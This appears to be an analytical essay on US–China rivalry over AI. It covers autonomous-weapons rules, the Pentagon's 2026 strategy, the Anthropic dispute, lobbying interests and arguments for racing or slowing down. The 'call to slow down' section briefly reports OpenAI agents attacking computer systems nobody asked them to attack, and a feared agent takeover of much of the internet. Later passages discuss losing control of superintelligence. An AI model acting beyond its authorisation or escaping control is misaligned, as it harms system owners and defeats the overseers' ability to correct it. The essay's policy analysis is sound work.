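France published its own limits on enhancing soldiers the day after Ratcliffe's article, in an opinion from an ethics committee that advises the armed forces ministry. The committee allowed research on enhancement, including drugs and implants, but rejected any enhancement that would take away a soldier's free will or control over the use of force, or keep him from returning to civilian life. It also rejected genetic enhancement for eugenic purposes. Florence Parly, the minister, said that France would not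 pursue invasive enhancements for the time being, but that "not everyone has the same scruples as us" and France had to prepare for that.

Parly's remark was a mild claim about rivals' recklessness. She used it to justify research but kept the limits, which applied whatever other armies did. This approach carries a danger seen earlier with germ weapons, where governments that began by studying a threat often ended up with a weapon.

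The subject came up again in April 2025, when the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, mentioned "the possibility of genetically enhanced soldiers" in a report and asked what it would mean for world order if China found a biological way to enhance people's cognitive abilities. The commission recommended that the government spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years. Klarenberg (2025), in *The Pentagon Is Using a Fabricated Chinese Threat*, objected that the commission had offered little concrete evidence of Chinese programmes. The criticism is fair for the claim about soldiers, but it does not justify the word "fabricated" in his title. The commission's case for spending also rested on medicine, farming and industry, where China's progress is easy to document.

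### Weapons that choose their own targets

There is more public evidence for judging arguments about autonomous weapons, because governments have published their policies. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, though people often say it does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

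The directive's main safeguard is an extra review, in which senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before fielding it. Some categories are exempt, including weapons that defend a base or a ship against a sudden attack while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense points out. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or officials had granted waivers. Later statements have been vaguer, so it is hard to say how much the review has restricted autonomous weapons.

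In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another body created by Congress, advised the United States not to support a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that countries could not agree on a definition or check compliance, and that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work was his deputy. Other members worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, companies that sold computing services to the government or hoped to.

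The commission also thought that well-designed autonomous weapons could be lawful and might make fewer mistakes than people do. This gave it a reason to oppose a ban even if China and Russia would obey one. The claim that their promises would be empty strengthened the commission's case, but it would probably have opposed a ban anyway.

### China's promises and purchases

China gave the commission grounds for suspicion. In April 2018 its diplomats told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. At about the same time, the Chinese air force announced a competition for autonomous drone swarms. China also defined these weapons very narrowly. A weapon counted only if it was lethal, operated with no human control from start to finish, could not be stopped once launched, killed indiscriminately, and could learn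 to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a ban on those terms would still let China build nearly everything the American directive covers.

In 2022 China repeated much the same list when it divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. The next year it abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the resolution and Russia voted against it.

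Not all Chinese military writers want machines in charge. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of a PLA command college, predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for people to follow. But in 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles on military AI and found many writers worried that AI systems were unreliable, hard to understand and difficult to control. Journal articles do not have the force of orders, but one would expect officers who had to use such weapons to have these worries.

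The PLA is buying the technology. The same Georgetown centre found 343 contracts for AI equipment in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, many of them for robotic vehicles and drones. In 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones they advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes on their own. This is good evidence of what China can build and wants to have, but much weaker evidence of whether an operator must approve an attack, since that may depend on software and standing orders that no contract describes.

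The commission's prediction has therefore never had a proper test, because there is no ban on autonomous weapons for China to break. China has proposed a ban that would require it to give up almost nothing. That is a reason to distrust the proposal, but it does not show that China would break a stricter ban.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

By 2026 the American government was loosening its own rules. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. The strategy described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't reliably do what their makers and users intend.

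The strategy called for the newest commercial AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by law, and it gave officials 180 days to write contracts for AI services that permitted "any lawful use". It also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

The memorandum mentions adversaries and the enemy several times but names no foreign country and does not claim that any rival has fewer scruples than the United States. It says that America already leads and must build on its lead. When Hegseth launched the strategy in Texas a few days later, he said dominance was necessary "so no adversary can exploit this technology", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*. The strategy's classified annexes may be more specific.

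The strategy resembles Lewis Strauss's first argument for the hydrogen bomb, which was that the United States should stay ahead whether or not the Soviets had scruples. News that China was keeping people in control of its weapons might not have changed the policy.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a public fight with Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on the military's classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, had begun to question the company's terms after he took over the AI portfolio in August 2025. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which he gave his version of the dispute.

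Michael put scenarios to Anthropic, including one in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a person to pick out the target. Anthropic offered an exception for that case, and then another for drone swarms. Michael decided that exceptions would not work, because he could not predict every use of AI for the next twenty years. He also feared that a company that restricted the use of its model might cut it off during an operation.

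On 24 February the Pentagon gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. It threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Michael told CBS News that the military had made "some very good concessions", including a written acknowledgement of the laws against spying on Americans. A person familiar with the talks told CBS News that Anthropic believed the wording would have let the restrictions be set aside at will.

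On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them and would put American troops and civilians at risk.

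Both sides talked about dangerous rivals. Michael's claim was about capability. He wanted autonomous drones and underwater vehicles to compete with countries such as China that, in SecurityWeek's words, "could do the same". Amodei wrote of the need to defeat "our autocratic adversaries" and said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He had also lobbied for controls on chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as China's army.

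They drew opposite conclusions because they were arguing about something else. An autonomous weapon that is likely to hit the wrong people harms the side that fields it, so that side should wait even if its rival does not. Amodei's argument about reliability is of this kind, and the way to answer it is with test results. Michael's missile scenario depended on how much time a defender has, not on whether China had any scruples. What China does with its weapons also has little bearing on whether the Pentagon should be free to analyse data about Americans in bulk.

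The two sides may also have been closer on the weapons themselves than the quarrel suggests. Semafor reports that Amodei said again at the February meeting that Claude could help automate missile defence. Another of Michael's examples, a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep, resembles the defensive weapons that the Pentagon's own directive exempts from senior review if someone supervises them. They still disagreed about who should set the limits. Michael thought Congress and the military should, and a government can reasonably object to letting a supplier decide how it may fight. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to interfere in particular operations, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

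In March the Pentagon went beyond choosing another supplier and formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, using a rule meant to keep foreign adversaries out of national security systems. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's limits alone could not restrain the American military, which could turn to other companies.

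The courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. That concern was about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier and did not depend on what China might do.

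Meanwhile, on 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the yearly review was meant to keep pace with rapidly changing AI. The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, quotes a further aim, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the signing to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a faster process shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026).

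### The understanding at Shenzhen

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on a limit for military AI. The agreement was separate from the general AI dialogue their governments had set up in September.

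Bessent described the limit in two ways, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The table applies each rule to a gun that a soldier can turn on and off, and that picks its own targets while it is on.

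| Rule | What it asks for | Is the gun allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 version | Appropriate human judgement, and senior review unless exempt | Yes, after review |
| China's list of unacceptable weapons, 2022 | No weapon that is beyond human control and cannot be stopped | Yes |
| Bessent's first version | A human involved in any military decision | Unclear, because a soldier turned it on |
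| Bessent's second version | A human involved in launching a major operation | Yes |

On the looser reading, neither country would have to give up anything it is known to be building. The understanding does extend one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's report mentions no written text or means of verification, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new one will work.

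Compliance would be very hard to check even with an agreed text. A nuclear test releases debris and a missile needs a launcher, but a drone looks the same from above whether or not an operator approved its attack, and a software update could remove the operator overnight. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue more generally that verification is "almost impossible against an adversary regime", because the same AI model can switch from harmless to hostile work within hours. They are probably right about verification. The two armies could show each other their rules and testing procedures, as Sir Edward Grey once hoped the British and German admiralties would exchange building plans, but neither is likely to open its combat software to the other.

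Dodge and Hochberg also claim that China favours agreements on AI partly because it "intends to cheat", and they cite German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties. The Soviet Union did break the ban on germ weapons, but it broadly kept to the limits on missile numbers. If a Chinese offer to accept limits counts as evidence of a plan to break them, no offer could count in China's favour. The same kind of reasoning kept John Foster Dulles from learning anything from Soviet troop cuts.

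A promise that can't be verified can still hold if a country loses little by keeping it when its rival doesn't. Neither Trump nor Xi has an obvious reason to want a machine to start a war for him, so each would probably keep that decision in human hands whatever the other did. But a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, and a drone may lose its radio link to jamming. Waiting for an operator in those cases could mean losing the fight, so they give each side the most reason to suspect that the other has stopped waiting. Bessent's second version does not cover them.

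## The claim that China will not hold back on AI, 2017–2026

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American politicians and technology companies have cited China ever since as a reason not to regulate AI or slow it down. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan.

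The claim about China comes in three versions. The mildest is that China is catching up in AI. A stronger one is that China is racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, so that it can dominate other countries. The strongest is that China will ignore safety along the way. China's 2017 AI plan was good evidence that it wanted to lead, but the plan also called for AI laws and ethical norms, which made it poor evidence that China would refuse limits.

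### The speakers and their interests

Sam Altman of OpenAI was using the second version by 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer notes that China's government has made no concerted move to pool its computing power, as a state AGI project would need to do.

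Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), used the first version in 2018, when senators questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

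Defence contractors wanted more public spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a supplier of AI training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The timing does not prove that the companies won these contracts because of the warnings.

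The table lists what the main speakers said and what they stood to gain. The quotations come from Transformer, Abiri, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

| Speaker | Words | Policy sought | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Fewer state laws, more data centres, freer use of copyrighted training data | Lower costs and fewer rules |
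| Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 2023 | A pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" | No pause, and later tighter controls on chip exports | Chinese rivals sell cheaper models |
| Meta, 2026 | "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" | Light regulation, especially by states | Avoiding rules on its products |
| Scale AI, 2025 | "America Must Win the AI War" | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |
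| Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz | "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" | No AI safety regulation | Investments in AI companies |
| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Freedom to export chips | Selling the chips |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | China's progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and export controls | Several members' employers sold to the government |
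| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | "a Manhattan Project-like program" | A state programme to build AGI first | Congress created it to look for risks from China |

A claim can be true even when the person making it stands to gain from it. The arms manager H. H. Mulliner was right about Krupp in 1906, and the Admiralty could check his letters against its attachés' reports. Governments find it harder to check what AI companies say, because the companies know more about the technology than almost anyone else. The companies also profit from how governments respond to it.

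Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny as the rest. Its chief executive has warned for years about the dangers of AI and has asked for regulation, which makes his warnings about China sound less self-serving than Nvidia's case for selling chips. But export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors by limiting their computing power, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, would also hold them back. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and by then led Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate committee that American leadership in several fields "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier" (Chhabra, 2025).

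### Opposite policies from one claim

Officials in three administrations have used the claim. In 2019 Mark Esper, defense secretary in the first Trump administration, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. Biden's officials used the claim to justify holding China back. In October 2022 they restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the development of AI.

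The technology analyst Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that many American policymakers thought whoever first reached something like AGI would win, because they could use it for strategic gain. On that view, the chips were as dangerous as weapons. Some of the policy's supporters had worked at research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, which had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

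On 20 January 2025, Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The British had made the same form of argument for using gas in 1915, but after a German gas attack. Sacks's evidence was R1, which showed that China could build a good model but not whether it would limit AI.

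The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 began by declaring a race for "global dominance". It called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. Several officials doubted that AGI was near, so they thought of victory as getting the world to use American technology. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China, with conditions.

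China's progress has therefore served as an argument both for withholding chips and for selling them. Whether to sell depends on how soon AGI might arrive and how quickly Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could replace Nvidia's chips, and very little on whether China would accept limits. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk early in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 could accept his estimate about chips and still agree with Nvidia that they should be sold to China.

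Officials also had personal and political ties to people with a stake in these decisions. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Meta and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

### The argument against state laws

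In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but he said he objected because the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

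The next year, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. The American Edge Project, which Meta funded, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposed policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

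Amodei accepted part of this argument but publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state regulation. He told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. But he concluded that the government should use export controls to widen the American lead, which would leave time for safety rules.

Abiri, a law professor in China, calls the appeal to national security a "nearly irresistible argument" against regulation. That seems too strong, because in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The growth in military spending fits her remark better than the Senate vote does.

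Neither Abiri nor Transformer tests whether talk of a race changes what people want. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same safety law to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one of them that the United States is racing China. Without such a comparison, readers could easily mistake the argument's popularity among lobbyists for evidence that it persuades people.

### How far the evidence supports each version

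The claim that China is catching up is largely true of its models. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, put the American lead at several months or more. China is much further behind in chips. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce four per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

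The claim that China is racing to superintelligence has less support. Its AI+ Initiative, the main statement of its AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American rivals.

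Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that Americans almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. He also co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article, so the two sources are not independent. Chinese leaders do talk about AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. But a government can want to lead in a technology and still doubt that superintelligence is near.

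Public documents can't rule out a secret programme. The Soviet Union hid tens of thousands of germ-weapons workers behind civilian institutes. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public". But a superintelligence project would probably be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

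The third version, that China will ignore safety, relies mostly on what Chinese companies do. Anthropic's paper says that these companies have weaker safety practices than American ones and often release open-weight models, from which users can remove the safeguards. This supports the claim that Chinese companies take less care, but anyone claiming that China accepts no limits would also have to account for its government's rules.

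### The call to slow down

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to superintelligence (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for limiting the pace of AI progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States then seek coordination with China. Anthropic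 committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever its competitors did.

Amodei had come to favor slowing down, but his view of China had not changed. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted to gain this time without giving up "the United States' lead in AI", and he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He told CBS News that the hardest dilemma was what to do if China refused to slow down.

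Altman and Musk responded favourably, but Trump did not. Within two days he told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force. He described the campaign as a conspiracy that benefited China, and European governments said halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump.

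On 15 September Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and the essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, thought companies should answer for what they made but that staying ahead of China was important. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a Congress too divided to act on its own and says Trump's allies dismiss the companies' fears as exaggerated or self-serving.

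David Sacks had already made the charge of self-interest in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge has some force. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed limits on its speed. A company in first place loses less from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

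In a second essay published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments and speed limits.

### Beijing's countercharge

While Trump was saying the slowdown would help China, Chinese officials said its purpose was to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States sought technological hegemony in AI. The foreign ministry's spokesman criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China had made a similar accusation at the United Nations in 2023, when its ambassador said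 "a certain developed country" was obstructing other countries' technology.

Chinese commentators gave more specific reasons. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate on the pace of AI development while cutting off its supply of chips and trying to widen the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted in the state-run Global Times that no company would slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

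The countercharge is accurate about part of the plan. Amodei asked for export controls and said openly that he wanted to preserve the American lead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz 2026) reports that he also told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China". But this does not show that the safety concerns were a pretext. Outside evaluators in Anthropic's offices do nothing to contain China, and Coxon, who had just resigned from the company in protest, shared the fear of losing control. The commerce ministry also treated a private citizen's essay as evidence of American policy, although the president had rejected the proposal.

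If the Chinese government saw every American safety proposal as an attempt at containment, it too would be assuming bad faith. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher quoted in the same Global Times article, accused Americans of assuming that other countries would treat the United States as it would treat them. Team B had accused the CIA of the same error, mirror-imaging.

American talk of a race has had some effect on Chinese discussion. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line about dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his job within a year. Liu wrote that other companies' models would replace him even if he stopped, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms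 race". He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu speaks only for himself, but his reasoning resembles that of the American companies he distrusts.

### The case for a lead

The best argument for staying ahead is that a lead gives a country time to make its AI safe. If the two countries are level, Amodei told ChinaTalk, each has to fear both that the other will dominate it and that the other's AI will be unsafe, so neither can risk stopping. But if the United States were "two years ahead," he said, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. The race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues supports this reasoning.

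The argument depends on the size of the lead. If China keeps working during a six-month American pause, a lead of 24 months shrinks to about 18, a lead of 12 months shrinks to about six, and a lead of six months disappears. In May 2026 Anthropic thought that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened export controls and stopped distillation. A lead that long would outlast a six-month pause, but the forecast depended on policies that the government had not adopted.

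Amodei likes export controls because they could lengthen the American lead without making American companies work faster. Abiri doubts that any lead in AI can last, because new methods spread within months. Anthropic replies that Chinese companies have kept up largely by evading the controls and copying American models. It also argues that a country with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better methods first. Abiri and Anthropic could both be right if leads have been short so far because the controls were evaded.

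The case for an American lead is stronger because agreements with China are hard to verify. Congress can bind all American companies with one law, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. Amodei suggested that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, which he thought worthwhile but no substitute for staying ahead. He thought the two governments would stop only if they had convincing evidence that AI threatened them both, and he urged supporters of a pause to find it.

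*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard complains that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. If China's government expected to be disarmed or overthrown, it would have a strong reason to act before the American lead became large.

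### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous in three ways. The simplest is that the United States might lose, since at most one side can win and China might speed up in response to American racing even if it is not racing now.

The second danger is war. A race could lead governments to hand more military decisions to machines, and it would be hard to judge who was ahead, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles. A country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this themselves, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither country is likely to start a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving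 itself.

The third danger is that nobody would control the result. Developers can build a powerful system faster if they don't make sure that it pursues the goals they intended. A race leaves less time for that work, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to share research. If several groups can build superintelligence, the least careful may decide what happens to everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning in a 2025 paper that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. Its three authors included Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang, who had placed the advertisement that January about winning the AI war.

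A calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a future in which the United States controls superintelligence has a value of 1, one in which China controls it has a value of v, and one in which nobody does has a value of 0. If both countries race, suppose that each is equally likely to finish first and that the winner loses control of its superintelligence with probability 0.4. If the United States drops out, suppose that China finishes first but, because it is under less pressure, loses control with probability 0.1.

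Racing is then worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5v), and dropping out is worth 0.9v. The two are equal when v is 0.5, so someone should race only if they think a Chinese victory would be less than half as good as an American one. If racing raised the chance of losing control to 0.7, the break-even value would fall to 0.2. So people who agree about everything China is doing can still disagree about whether to race it.

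A secure lead would be better than either choice. If the United States were certain to finish first and could work slowly enough to keep the risk at 0.1, the outcome would be worth 0.9. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, promised this outcome in a 2024 essay that urged the United States to build a "healthy lead" and spend part of it on safety. The essay also called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, and he soon started a hedge fund that invested in those industries.

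Rendall and colleagues reply that a government that has won a lead may not use it to improve safety. They think the Trump administration has pursued dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people wanted. Trump's response in September supports their view, since he rejected a slowdown while saying America was ahead. But Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord on superintelligence had since advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and they say Aschenbrenner assumed China would let the United States finish first.

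They are not confident about a worldwide ban either, because governments might refuse the monitoring it would need, and better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They have more hope for joint safety research, which would improve the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to keep control of it. Amodei has expressed a similar view, telling ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

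## What China and the United States have done about AI safety

People who claim that China will not hold back on AI seldom judge the United States by the same measures. Companies in both countries have made safety promises, outsiders have tested models from both, and both governments have made decisions about AI. The United States does better on some of these measures and China on others.

### Chips and models

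China is weakest in computing power. According to an analysis of company product plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce an estimated 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. This doesn't mean that Huawei will make fewer chips, since the percentage would also halve if its output stayed level while Nvidia's doubled.

Comparing these two companies leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the American chips that Chinese companies have bought or rent in data centres abroad. Anthropic cites a broader estimate that tighter American controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

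The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. Anthropic estimates it at several months or more but acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, but their executives also name the chip shortage as a main constraint, and one said that supplying restricted American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

So the mildest version of the claim, that China is close behind, is true of AI models but not of chips. How long China's models can stay close depends on whether its companies can keep making up for the chip shortage with better methods, copied models and foreign chips.

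### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, calls the story of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it misdescribes what China is doing and that repeating it could make it come true.

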